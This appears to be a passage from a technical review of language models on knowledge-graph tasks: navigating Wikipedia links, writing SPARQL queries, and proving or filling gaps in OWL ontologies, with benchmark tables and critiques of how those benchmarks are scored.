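| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 56.0 | 18.0 |
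| DeepSeek R1 | 91.0 | 54.7 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0 | 56.7 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 50.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5 | 39.3 | 7.0 |

With only 100 hard games, a score of 29% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the order of the models in the middle of the table means little. The drop from easy to hard games is much larger than that margin. Models released since then may do better.

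The game is also easier than it looks, because on the roughly 29% of pages with more than 50 links, the program shows only the 50 closest to the target. When Ziomek and colleagues kept only the best link and filled the rest of the list with random ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 53% to 33% on medium games and from 10% to 3% on hard ones. GPT-5 mini's score did not fall on medium games but fell from 11% to 7% on hard ones. Scores for most of the open models they tested hardly changed.

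In most of the games that Ziomek and colleagues read closely, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 began sensibly, moving from a narrow topic to a broad page with many links, such as "France", as people often do. When this didn't work, they often returned to pages they had already visited. Gemini 3 did so in 86% of the hard games and won only 10% of those, while it won every hard game in which it didn't repeat a page. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a page in 92% of its hard games. Ziomek and colleagues report its win rate in those games as both 1% and 12%, but only 12% is consistent with its overall score of 18%.

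In one game, Gemini 3 had to reach Rojhuwas, a village in India, and by the eighth step it was at the nearest town. It then spent nearly all its remaining steps moving back and forth between that town and the next. Each prompt listed the pages it had visited, and in nearly all the games with loops that Ziomek and colleagues read, the model wrote that it was repeating itself. It sometimes recovered, as in another game where it circled around Athens and the Parthenon until step 26, then chose Ephesus and reached the target.

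Across models, the success rate was about one point lower for each extra point in loop frequency. Games that go badly last longer, which gives them more chances to include a repeat, so this correlation does not show that loops cause the failures.

A program could forbid returning to a page. Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026) did this in *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, using the full English Wikipedia, 100 steps per game and older models. The best models, including o3-mini and GPT-4o, succeeded about as often as people but needed more steps. The number of extra steps the models took, unlike the people's, followed the pattern expected if every step had the same chance of ending the game, however long the search had lasted. The human figures are a rough guide because they come from nine players who reported their own results in 109 games under a ten-minute limit. Hickey and colleagues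 did not run the same models with repeats allowed, so it is unclear how much the rule helped.

Some of the difference between models comes from how well they know which pages link to which. Ziomek and colleagues asked each model whether one page linked to another. Among models without special training in reasoning, those that answered better also won more games. Reasoning models won up to 20 points more than others with the same knowledge.

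Training on the game helped mainly with short routes. Ziomek and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the link closest to the target. Its success rate rose from 22.5% to 67.5% on easy games but only from 1.3% to 4.6% on medium ones, and it never won a hard game. Each training example rewarded a single click, so the model never had to recover from a bad click.

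## How well do models translate questions into graph queries?

When a language model writes a SPARQL query instead of searching the graph, the database considers every triple that matches the query and does not discard 94 of 97 Oscar winners or lose names from a long list. The answer is right only if the query means the same as the question and the graph contains the necessary facts.

Current models usually write SPARQL that runs, and on small graphs the strongest ones usually capture the question's meaning. On large public graphs they often choose the wrong relation, and the query then returns a wrong answer or nothing, without an error.

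### One question, three queries

Irène Joliot-Curie was the daughter of Marie Curie and the mother of Hélène. Suppose that a graph contains five triples about them:

| Head | Relation | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Irène | mother | Marie |
| Hélène | mother | Irène |
| Marie | birthplace | Warsaw |
| Irène | birthplace | Paris |
| Hélène | birthplace | Paris |

The question is "In which city was Irène's mother born?", and a correct query is:

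```
SELECT DISTINCT ?city WHERE {
  :Irene :mother ?m .
  ?m :birthplace ?city .
}
```

The first line makes the database return each value of ?city only once. The second line is a triple with a variable in place of its tail. It matches only (Irène, mother, Marie), so ?m is Marie. ?m must have the same value in the third line, so only Marie's birthplace matches and the answer is Warsaw.

If the model reverses the relation and writes `?m :mother :Irene` in the second line, the query matches people whose mother is Irène. The database then finds Hélène and returns Paris, which is wrong but looks plausible.

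Or suppose the model gets the second line right but writes `?x :birthplace ?city` in the third. The two lines no longer share a variable, so nothing connects the city to Irène's mother. The database returns everyone's birthplace, here Warsaw and Paris. The query would pass a test that checks only whether the right answer is among those returned. Its F1 score is 67 on this graph, but would be close to zero on a graph of millions of people.

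Earlier models often reversed triples or used the wrong variables. In *Modern Baselines for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* (2022), these two mistakes made up most of the errors of two of the three models. In *Integrating Multi-Head Convolutional Encoders with Cross-Attention for Improved SPARQL Query Translation* (2024), about 23 of 100 sampled errors involved a reversed triple. An automatic correction step raised this to 34 because it ignored the direction of triples.

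### Valid queries and correct queries

A correct query has to follow the grammar of SPARQL, use identifiers that exist in the graph, and have the same meaning as the question. A database normally reports an error only when a query breaks the grammar. If an identifier does not exist, no triple matches and the result is empty.

Identifiers are a particular problem in Wikidata because they are codes. "Mother" is P25, "father" is P22 and "birthplace" is P19. A model that confuses P25 with P22 writes a valid query about Irène's father, Pierre Curie, and gets Paris again. Models also recall codes from training when they shouldn't. According to *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025), a model asked to write a query for an imaginary graph used the real Wikidata identifier instead.

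Models still write queries that fail to run. *Agentic SPARQL* (2026) tested systems built on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B on questions whose answers were spread over several databases, and 75.7% of their 38,886 queries ran. That setting is unusually hard, and the figure combines results from a strong model and a small one.

In a simpler setting, most wrong queries run. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GGC*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write queries about films, and it returned the right answers for 90.2% of 31,570 test questions. Of the 3,085 queries marked wrong, 650 had syntax errors, 2,397 had the wrong meaning, and in the remaining 38 the reference query was at fault. A system that corrected only queries that failed to run would therefore miss more than three quarters of the mistakes. The returned answers had a recall of 86% but a precision of only 38%, so many of the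 wrong queries were probably too broad, like the one with the lost variable.

### Small graphs: LLM-KG-Bench 3

Meyer, Frey and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of models on such tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Related Tasks*. They ran 41 models on 26 tasks with version 3 of their test program, LLM-KG-Bench, for a total of 45,500 dialogues. Each of the ten proprietary models did every task 20 times, and each of the 31 open models did every task 50 times. The newest models tested date from April 2025.

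Eleven of the tasks concern SPARQL. In one, the model repairs a query with a syntax error. In another, it receives a query and a small graph and has to work out what the query returns. In the other nine, it writes a query for a question, given the graph, part of it, its schema (the classes and relations it uses) or a list of identifiers. After a mistake, the program can describe the problem and let the model try again. The score for a written query is

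score = 0.2 × parses + 0.8 × F1

where "parses" is 0 or 1 and F1 runs from 0 to 1. A query that runs but returns nothing right therefore scores 0.2. These are some of the combined scores for all the SPARQL tasks:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.73 |
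| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.11 |

Strong models differ from weak ones mostly in how well they get the meaning of a query right, rather than its syntax. Even the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters handled syntax well but did badly at everything else. About a quarter of the models were almost perfect, with only slight trouble getting the meaning right. Size matters, but so does training on code, since the two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters are 12 points apart. The code models DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder did well on the other SPARQL tasks but were poor at working out what a query returns. Letting models correct their first answer clearly helped Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but most other models gained less.

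These scores are weak evidence of how models perform on large graphs. The smallest graph has 29 triples, and there are only five questions for each dataset, so the repetitions mainly show how consistently a model answers the same few questions. The score also combines whether a query parses with whether it returns the right answer. If its five components count equally, a model whose queries all parsed but never returned a right answer would still get 0.48. Meyer and colleagues also point out that they check only the results, and a wrong query can return the right result. If the question were where Irène's father was born, a query for Irène's birthplace would get full marks, because both were born in Paris.

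### The biomedical study

Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, tested five models on five specialised graphs, including DrugBank, which covers medicines, and NeuroSynth, which links terms to brain regions. Each model wrote a query and a program ran it. A query counted as correct if its result equalled that of a reference query. The table gives percentages, and its last three columns show how often the final answer exactly matched the reference.

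| Model | Query parses | Same result as reference | One hop | Several hops | Complex reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96 | 91 | 95 | 88 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 92 | 86 | 90 | 72 | 70 |
| Llama 3 | 87 | 72 | 88 | 55 | 50 |
| Qwen | 85 | 70 | 86 | 54 | 48 |
| BioGPT | 89 | 63 | 80 | 45 | 42 |

GPT-5.1's queries parse 5 points more often than they return the right result, while the gap is 26 points for BioGPT, a model specialised in biomedicine. In LLM-KG-Bench, weaker models also had much more trouble with meaning than with grammar.

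The exact figures are less reliable because there were only 150 questions: 50 with one hop, 70 with several and 30 that required more complex reasoning. GPT-5.1's fall from 95% to 88% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it could be due to chance. The other four models fell by 18 to 35 points, which chance would not easily explain.

The percentages also don't fit the number of questions. An accuracy of 95% on 50 questions would mean 47.5 right answers, and no whole number of right answers gives 88% on 70 questions or 85% on 30, even with rounding. Averages over several runs could produce such figures, but Sarabadani and colleagues describe only one pass through the questions. They also describe confidence intervals and significance tests in their methods but report no results from them. Surprisingly, BioGPT, which was trained on biomedical abstracts, wrote valid queries more often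 than Llama 3.

Without the graph, GPT-5.1 still scored 92%, 80% and 78% on the three kinds of question, so writing queries improved its accuracy by only 3 to 8 points.

### Choosing among thousands of relations

DBpedia, a large graph that programs extract from Wikipedia, is a much harder test. In *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Soru and Oyewale (2026) gave six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, tools to look up entities, list nearby relations and run draft queries. The models' queries matched the reference for only 15–23% of the questions. The models got operations such as counting and removing duplicates right 66–84% of the time, but the relations only 17–29% of the time.

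Soru and Oyewale then let a language model revise the system's prompts, rules and code, producing nine versions. Accuracy on entities rose from 25% to about 60%, but accuracy on relations stayed between 20% and 31%, and overall accuracy never exceeded 22%.

DBpedia has many relations that nearly duplicate each other, as their example shows. The question was "How many unique authors have written science fiction novels?", and three queries that all ran without error gave very different counts:

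| Query | How it selects the works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "literary genre" is science fiction | 2,892 |
| Claude's first attempt | "genre" is science fiction | 1,116 |
| Claude's second attempt | as above, and the work has the type "novel" | 0 |

None of these is clearly right. The reference query counts authors before removing duplicates, so someone who wrote ten such novels counts ten times, although the question asks for unique authors. It also doesn't check that the works are novels. The query that does check returns nothing, because few works in DBpedia are typed as novels. A low match rate therefore partly reflects flaws in the reference queries.

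Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL-LLM*, also found faulty reference queries. Their questions came from the same source, the 2025 edition of the yearly TEXT2SPARQL competition, and included the one about science fiction authors. Of 43 errors their system made, 20 used a relation from the wrong one of DBpedia's two vocabularies, such as `dbp:origin` instead of `dbo:origin`. In another 11, they judged the system's query more accurate than the reference. None involved sorting or limiting results, as in questions about the largest or highest.

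Their system, SPARQL-LLM, narrows the choice of relations by adding solved examples to the prompt. It splits the question into simpler ones, finds similar questions with known queries, and adds these to the prompt along with the relevant part of the schema. It won all four parts of the competition's 2026 edition, as Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*. The scores below are F1, adjusted in the company tasks for questions where the order of the answers matters:

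| Task | SPARQL-LLM | Second place | Soru and Oyewale, with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, English | 72 | 61 | 32 |
| DBpedia, Spanish | 78 | 49 | 37 |
| Company graph, English | 85 | 64 | 32 |
| Company graph, German | 81 | 62 | 35 |

SPARQL-LLM did better on the company graph than on DBpedia, although the company graph was private, so no model could have seen it in training. One likely reason is that the company graph's ontology has only 30 relations. The comparison between systems is less clear because each task had only 50 questions, and SPARQL-LLM ran on GPT-5.2 while the runner-up used the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

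Experiments with the 2025 questions give better evidence about the system's design because they changed one part at a time. Removing the solved examples hurt performance most, but using more than five to ten brought almost no gain. Removing information about classes hurt performance only on the company graph, presumably because the model already knew much of DBpedia's schema.

### Running and repairing a query

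A model can run a query, look at the result and fix its mistakes, but how much this helps depends on the feedback. Before SPARQL-LLM accepts a query, a program parses it, compares each triple pattern with the schema, and sends the model a list of errors with possible fixes, for up to three rounds. In one example, the model asked for the label of a kind of entry that has no labels. The program listed the relations that such an entry does have, and the model chose one. Performance declined when Smeros and colleagues removed this check.

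Models can also learn to use feedback. In *Learning to Refine*, Vossebeld and Wang (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters to run and revise its queries, rewarding it only for the outcome. It correctly answered 49.7% of the questions in a Wikidata test, 17.5 percentage points more than the best untrained system that could also revise its queries. The test included only questions with a single answer, and the entities were already identified.

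An error message identifies the problem, but an empty result could mean a reversed relation, a wrong identifier or a fact that the graph lacks. *AutoSchema* (2026) treats an empty result as a sign that the entity, relation, path or source may be wrong, and after two failures it prompts the model to try something else. Soru and Oyewale's system keeps trying until it gets a result of the expected kind or runs out of attempts. It would wrongly accept Paris as the birthplace of Irène's mother, since Paris is a city, and reject a correct query whose answer is missing from the graph.

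Asking a model to correct queries can also break ones that were right. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues trained a second model to correct the first model's queries. When it rewrote every query, accuracy rose only from 90.2% to 92.3%. When it rewrote only the 9% or so that a small classifier had flagged as likely wrong, accuracy rose to 98.3%. These figures imply that rewriting every query broke about 7% of the correct ones, roughly 2,000 queries. The classifier saw only the question and the query. Adding feedback from running the query raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, probably because most wrong queries run without an error. The results cover only one domain, films, and the classifier was trained on the first model's mistakes, so a different first model would probably need a new classifier.

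Another approach is to keep unsuitable relations away from the model. *SAGA* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) checks each entity's type against the domain of each relation, which is the kind of thing that can be the relation's head. For the novel *The Call of the Wild*, this removes 12 of 24 relations, such as those that apply only to people or countries. Relations without a known domain stay in. On each of nine question sets, *SAGA*'s F1 was higher than the best other system's, by 2.4 to 20.3 points on Wikidata and 0.2 to 11.2 points on Freebase. Fewer queries came back empty on all five Wikidata sets for which the paper reports this. Type checks can't catch every mistake, though. For example, the reversed query about Irène's mother passes because Irène and Hélène are both people.

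### What a query cannot return

The main advantage of a query is that anyone who knows SPARQL can read it and spot errors such as a reversed relation. When a model recalls the wrong city from memory, nobody can see why. The database also returns the same answer to a query every time, as long as the graph doesn't change.

But a query that runs as written can still return a wrong answer if the graph contains errors. One of the competition's questions asked which country has the highest population. The reference query returned Mudikandam, a village in India, because the data gave it 9.2 quintillion inhabitants and the query didn't restrict results to countries. SPARQL-LLM's query had that restriction, but it returned the Commonwealth of Nations, which DBpedia wrongly classes as a country.

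Missing facts cause a similar problem. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a model that found the right entry for the novel *Writers & Lovers* but got no publisher, because Wikidata listed none. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, because they always return an answer. SPARQL handles these with ASK queries, which return "true" if the pattern matches something and "false" otherwise (Orogat, Liu and El-Roby, *CBench*, 2021). This treats missing facts as false, which is known as the closed-world assumption, so a query about Marie Curie's French citizenship would wrongly return "false" if the graph lacked that fact.

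A fact that follows from stored facts can still be within reach if the query includes the rule. The graph above has no "grandmother" relation, but this query finds Hélène's grandmothers:

```
SELECT ?g WHERE {
  :Helene (:mother|:father)/:mother ?g .
}
```

The vertical bar means "or" and the slash means "followed by", so the query looks for the mother of Hélène's mother or father, and returns Marie. A plus sign after a relation means "one or more times", so a query can find that a city in Ontario is in Canada. The model has to build the grandmother query from parent relations, because the graph doesn't store grandparents, and it has to include the father's side. If it writes `:Helene :grandmother ?g` instead, the query translates the question faithfully but returns nothing.

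Alternatively, a reasoner can add the grandmother triples in advance, so the simple query works. SPARQL-LLM skips full reasoning of this kind to keep its answers fast. Its check uses inferred facts only if the schema already contains them, so it can't guarantee that a query has the right meaning.

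## Can models work out what an ontology implies?

A reasoner can add Hélène's grandmothers to the graph only if the ontology states what a grandmother is. Several groups have tested whether language models can also work out what an ontology implies.

Models from 2025 followed long chains of subclass statements with few mistakes, but they often failed when a short conclusion depended on many statements at once. Reasoners already derive these conclusions exactly, so a language model may be more useful for suggesting statements that an ontology lacks. Models can often judge whether a conclusion is plausible, but they are much worse at identifying exactly which statements are missing.

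### OWL and the logic EL

In OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a class is a set of things, and the statements in an ontology are called axioms. The simplest kind of axiom, written "A ⊑ B", makes A a subclass of B, which means that every A is a B. Definitions are written "A ≡ B", which means that every A is a B and every B is an A.

Many biomedical ontologies need only a small part of OWL, a logic called EL. It builds larger classes out of named ones in two ways:

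- "A and B" is the class of things that belong to both A and B.
- "r some B" is the class of things that have the relation r to at least one B. For example, "affects some appendix" is the class of everything that affects at least one appendix.

The second form, a "some" restriction, requires that an appendix exist without identifying which one. A triple cannot express this because it needs a named tail.

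EL has no "not", so an ontology written entirely in EL can never contradict itself. A world containing a single thing that belongs to every class and has every relation to itself satisfies any EL axiom. An EL ontology can therefore entail that appendicitis is a bowel disease but never that it is not a lung disease. A reasoner can find only that the axioms don't entail that it is one, which leaves the question open. Full OWL can express "not", "only" and "exactly two", so it can also rule things out.

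### Three axioms, one conclusion

Here are three simplified medical axioms:

```
appendicitis ⊑ affects some appendix
appendix ⊑ bowel part
affects some bowel part ⊑ bowel disease
```

They entail that appendicitis is a bowel disease:

1. Take any case of appendicitis and call it x. By the top axiom, x affects something that is an appendix. Call that thing y.
2. Every appendix is a bowel part, so y is a bowel part.
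3. Therefore x affects some bowel part.
4. Whatever affects some bowel part is a bowel disease, so x is a bowel disease.

Since x could be any case of appendicitis, the conclusion holds for every case. In general, if A is a subclass of "r some B", B is a subclass of B1, and "r some B1" is a subclass of A1, then A is a subclass of A1.

The direction of the last axiom matters. If it stated only that every bowel disease affects some part of the bowel, it would not imply that appendicitis is a bowel disease, because a condition could affect the bowel without being a bowel disease.

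Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, use this pattern to explain why some conclusions are harder than others. A justification is a set of axioms that entails a conclusion but would not if any axiom were removed. A conclusion's distance is the number of steps between named classes on the shortest path up the hierarchy. Here the justification has three axioms, but the distance is one because no named class lies between appendicitis and bowel disease. In a plain chain, such as "every A is a B, every B is a C, every C is a D", the number of axioms equals the distance. A conclusion is complex when the number of axioms in its justification is much larger than its distance.

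A model can follow a plain chain by matching names, because each axiom ends with the class that the next one begins with. In the appendicitis example, no axiom begins with "affects some appendix", so the model has to replace "appendix" with "bowel part" inside that expression before it can apply the last axiom.

### Writing proofs

Yang, Chen and Sattler tested whether models can write such proofs. They took 350 conclusions from Snomed CT, a medical ontology with more than 350,000 axioms, and 70 each from FoodOn, which covers food, and GO-Plus, which covers genes. The distances ranged from 4 to 16. In the main tests, they replaced all the names with symbols such as A7 and r3, so models could not answer from medical knowledge.

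The prompt listed the axioms of one justification in random order, mixed with an equal number of irrelevant ones. The model then had three tasks:

- **Extraction.** List the axioms that the conclusion needs.
- **Simplification.** Reduce each axiom to the part that matters. If the ontology defines a bowel disease as whatever affects some bowel part, the proof above needs only one direction of that definition.
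- **Derivation.** Write out the proof step by step.

ELK, a reasoner for EL, found the justifications and checked the steps. Every conclusion was true, and the prompt told the models that only half of the axioms were necessary, so they had to explain each conclusion but never decide whether it followed.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best. With a worked example and five rules of inference in the prompt, it wrote a fully correct proof for 98% of the GO-Plus conclusions, 89% of the FoodOn ones and 78% of the Snomed CT ones. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters scored 68%, 67% and 53%, respectively. The older Qwen2.5 of the same size nearly always used the required format, but only 7% of its Snomed CT proofs were correct. Without the rules in the prompt, Qwen3's score on Snomed CT fell to 18%. Removing them hardly affected o4-mini, which had presumably already learned them.

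Scoring was strict, with one faulty step making a whole proof wrong. In one Snomed CT proof, Qwen3 reasoned correctly and used an axiom in its explanation of a step, but it left that axiom off the step's list of premises, so the step as listed does not follow.

The scores for GO-Plus and FoodOn are high partly because most of their axioms are plain subclass statements, so most proofs are chains. On Snomed CT, too, o4-mini and Qwen3 did well whenever the distance equalled the number of axioms, however long the chain was. To study the other cases, Yang, Chen and Sattler collected 261 more Snomed CT conclusions that needed at least three more axioms than their distance. Without rules or a worked example, o4-mini wrote a correct proof for about 17% of these, compared with 74% of the original set. When it produced an answer in the required format, its list of axioms overlapped with the correct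 list by 94% on average, so it could usually find the right axioms but often failed to combine them into a proof.

### Irrelevant axioms

A real ontology has far more than one irrelevant axiom for every necessary one. Yang, Chen and Sattler therefore tested o4-mini on Snomed CT with more irrelevant axioms per necessary one, again without giving it rules or a worked example. The table gives percentages, and its last column counts answers in the wrong format as failures.

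| Irrelevant axioms for each needed one | Answers in the required format | Correct proofs among those | Correct proofs among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 80 | 74 |
| 5 | 81 | 73 | 59 |
| 10 | 78 | 64 | 50 |
| 20 | 62 | 56 | 35 |

Some of the answers in the wrong format may have been unfinished, because each model could write at most 5,000 tokens. Qwen3 reached that limit on a conclusion that needed 15 axioms. Doubling the limit barely helped o4-mini in a version of the test with axioms in English, but that version had only one irrelevant axiom for each needed one. The limit could matter more with twenty irrelevant axioms for each needed one, since the model has more to read and probably more to reason about. But the limit cannot explain why the share of finished proofs that were correct also fell, from 80% to 56%. The conclusions that the model finished were probably the easier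 ones, in which case 56% overstates its accuracy on all of them.

The kind of irrelevant material seems to matter as well as the amount. Yang, Chen and Sattler chose irrelevant axioms that were close in meaning to the conclusion. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that models reason for longer and are less accurate as irrelevant material more closely resembles the question, but that making the material longer does not lengthen their reasoning.

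Unrelated rules did much less harm in a test of newer open models. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 models chains of "if X then Y" rules with meaningless labels. Most models stayed near 100% accuracy on chains of up to 128 steps. When up to 128 unrelated rules surrounded a four-step chain, only some models got worse.

These results are weaker than they look because the right answer to every one of those questions was "true", so a model that always answered "true" would have scored 100%. In a further test, a premise contradicted a step in the middle of the chain, and the expected answer was "indeterminate". Models without special training in reasoning scored almost zero, as would a model that always answers "true". But "true" is defensible here, because contradictory premises can't all be true and so, by the definition of entailment, they entail every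 statement. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not tell the models which answer to give when premises conflict. A reasoner would normally report the contradiction.

### A multiple-choice test checked by a reasoner

*Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues, October 2026) covers more recent models, though it is less clear what the benchmark measures. It consists of multiple-choice questions generated from three ontologies: 112 about pizza, 2,491 about materials and 15,216 about diseases. Each question asks which of four descriptions best fits a class.

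One question is about grain boundaries, the surfaces where crystals in a material meet. In the materials ontology, a grain boundary has exactly two members, each a crystal with some angle of misalignment. A program made the wrong options by changing one part of this description:

- "Exactly one" member instead of two. This contradicts the ontology.
- "Some" member instead of exactly two. This follows from the ontology, because anything with exactly two such members has at least one.
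- Exactly two "alloy crystals" instead of crystals. This neither follows from the ontology nor contradicts it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested, scored 77% on pizza and 75% on each of the other two. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 64% to 70%, and the weakest model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 41% to 54%.

Vaidya and colleagues state that a reasoner verified every wrong option as incorrect. What the reasoner actually determined is how each option relates to the ontology, and many of the "wrong" options are entailed. These are the shares of wrong options in each group, in percent:

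| Ontology | Entailed | Neither entailed nor contradictory | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Materials | 38 | 61 | 1 |
| Diseases | 52 | 46 | 2 |

Nearly all the entailed options are like "some member" above, true but less specific than the right answer. Vaidya and colleagues call these "weakenings". They discarded entailed options that were more specific than the intended answer because those would also be correct, but by the same standard the weakenings are correct too. The weakenings are wrong only because of the word "best" in the question, which a reader has to take as "most specific". That is a normal convention in multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't follow from logic.

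Marking entailed options as wrong could affect the scores a great deal. The disease ontology entails 52% of the wrong options. A model that knew exactly what the ontology entails but chose at random among the entailed options would score between 40% and 61%, depending on how those wrong options are spread over the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above that, so it must often have preferred the more specific description. But the benchmark does not report accuracy for each kind of wrong option, so its results don't show whether the quarter of answers marked wrong were false or merely vague.

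In the materials and disease ontologies, hardly any wrong option contradicts the axioms, because a contradiction usually needs an axiom stating that two classes share no members. The pizza ontology has 77 such axioms for 85 classes, while the disease ontology has 26 for 9,969. Many of the other wrong options are therefore unknown under the open-world assumption, not false. For example, nothing in the materials ontology rules out a grain boundary between two alloy crystals.

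The questions also keep the real class names, and the prompt does not include any axioms. The model sees only the question and four options, and must reply with a single letter. It may know about crystals from its training text, or it may have read the public ontology itself. The right answer is an axiom about the class or one inherited from a broader class, so finding it takes little or no inference. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, gained only 3 to 8 points when it could reason before answering, which is consistent with a test that depends mostly on knowledge. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that questions about conclusions the ontology does not state would better separate reasoning from prior knowledge.

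In the proof study, by contrast, models received the axioms they needed, but the classes appeared as symbols they could not recognise. Adding the real medical names alongside the symbols did not improve Qwen3's scores, and usually lowered them when the prompt also listed the rules.

### Leaving the inference to a reasoner

If the axioms are already in OWL, a reasoner can draw the conclusions, so a language model isn't needed. A model is more useful if the premises are in ordinary language or some are missing.

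When a model translates premises from ordinary language into logic for a theorem prover, one bad translation can spoil the whole problem. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) checks each step of the model's argument separately. The model writes a proof, listing the premises that each step uses, and answers "true", "false" or "uncertain". A prover then discards the steps it cannot confirm. An answer of "true" or "false" stands, but if the answer is "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the statement, and then its opposite, from the premises and the confirmed steps.

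This is suited to correcting a common mistake, in which the model derives useful intermediate facts but stops before the conclusion and answers "uncertain". Averaged over five models, the system correctly answered 88.4% of the problems in FOLIO, a set written by experts, and 78.8% in ProverQA, whose problems take six to nine steps. The best competing system scored 83.1% and 73.9%. Across four sets of problems, the prover corrected 326 wrong answers and changed 19 correct answers to wrong ones.

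The confirmed steps already follow from the premises, so they add nothing logically. They probably help because a short step is easier to translate correctly than a whole problem. However, the prover's check is reliable only if the translation is correct, and a wrong "true" or "false" from the model is not corrected.

### Finding the missing axioms

Ontologies are incomplete, and a reasoner cannot derive a conclusion if an axiom it needs is absent. Models can detect such gaps. Yang, Chen and Sattler took a set of Snomed CT examples written in English, removed one to four necessary axioms from half of them, and asked o4-mini whether the axioms given were sufficient for the conclusion. Its F1 was about 93. A reasoner could answer that question without error, but it would not suggest what to add.

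Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeurOWL*, combine the two. Their example is a small ontology in which every cat is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, but which lacks the axiom that every pet cat is a cat. The question is whether every pet cat is an animal. NeurOWL proceeds as follows:

1. A reasoner checks whether the conclusion already follows. Here it does not.
2. The system collects classes just below "animal" and just above "pet cat" in the hierarchy, and a language model judges which of them would close the gap. In the example, the model accepts both "every pet cat is a mammal" and "every pet cat is a cat". The system keeps only the axiom about cats, because the one about mammals follows from it.
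3. If no nearby class works, the system searches the whole ontology for one that could link the two, using a smaller model that scores how likely one class is to be a subclass of another. The language model then judges the best candidates.
4. If that also fails, the language model judges the original conclusion directly.

The answer comes with an explanation, here the new axiom about pet cats and the two existing ones. The conclusion follows logically from these axioms, but the new one is still the model's guess.

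To test the system, Yang, Chen and colleagues removed axioms from FoodOn, Snomed CT and a version of the Gene Ontology, then asked about conclusions that follow from the full ontology but not from the remaining axioms. In the table below, the false candidates replace the correct class with a nearby class in the hierarchy. The first three rows cover named classes, and the last two cover "some" restrictions. The language model was Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, and all scores are F1.

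| Test | Model judges the conclusion directly | NeurOWL | NeurOWL, if every linking class must also be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodOn | 79 | 85 | 68 |
| Snomed CT | 73 | 86 | 57 |
| Gene Ontology | 60 | 77 | 49 |
| Snomed CT, "some" | 77 | 78 | 16 |
| Gene Ontology, "some" | 48 | 67 | 13 |

None of the true conclusions follows from the reduced ontologies, so the reasoner alone could not have confirmed any of them. The scores therefore measure how well the system fills gaps. The system is usually better than the model alone at judging whether a conclusion is plausible, but it often gives the wrong reason, especially for "some" restrictions. The main difficulty with these restrictions is the search, because an ontology with thousands of classes and dozens of relations allows an enormous number of them. When the system had to search all of them in the Gene Ontology, a right one was among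 the top 100 candidates only 21% of the time.

Language models don't always judge plausibility best either. When the false candidates were random classes, the small scoring model alone reached an F1 of 96 on named classes in the Gene Ontology, compared with 83 for NeurOWL. The scoring model was trained on the ontology, which has many chemical terms that the language model may handle poorly. NeurOWL did better when the false candidates were harder.

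These tests also rely on the closed-world assumption, counting a conclusion as false if the full ontology does not entail it. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 review the 5,000 difficult false candidates, and it judged 202 valid and 286 uncertain. Removing all 488 raised the scores slightly and did not change which method was best. Claude's judgement is only a rough check, because it failed to recognise 5 of 50 conclusions known to be true.

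### Proposing axioms from names alone

NeurOWL can use the rest of the ontology as a guide. In *Ontology Learning with LLMs*, Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on a harder task, OntoAxiom, in which the model is given only the names of classes and relations and has to propose the axioms. The benchmark contains 2,771 axioms from nine ontologies on subjects such as railways, music and pizza.

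Scores were low. OpenAI's o1 did best with an average F1 of 20, followed by o4-mini with 19. Only about a quarter of the axioms that o1 proposed were in the answer key. A person would have to check the rest, because a reasoner applies a wrong axiom to every case. Subclass axioms were the easiest, with an average F1 of 36 over all models, compared with 4 for domain constraints and 3 for range constraints. The models also did better on familiar subjects, averaging 64 on subclass axioms in FOAF, a well-known ontology about people, but 22 on those in the music ontology. FOAF appears in many papers and tutorials, so models may have memorized some of its axioms.

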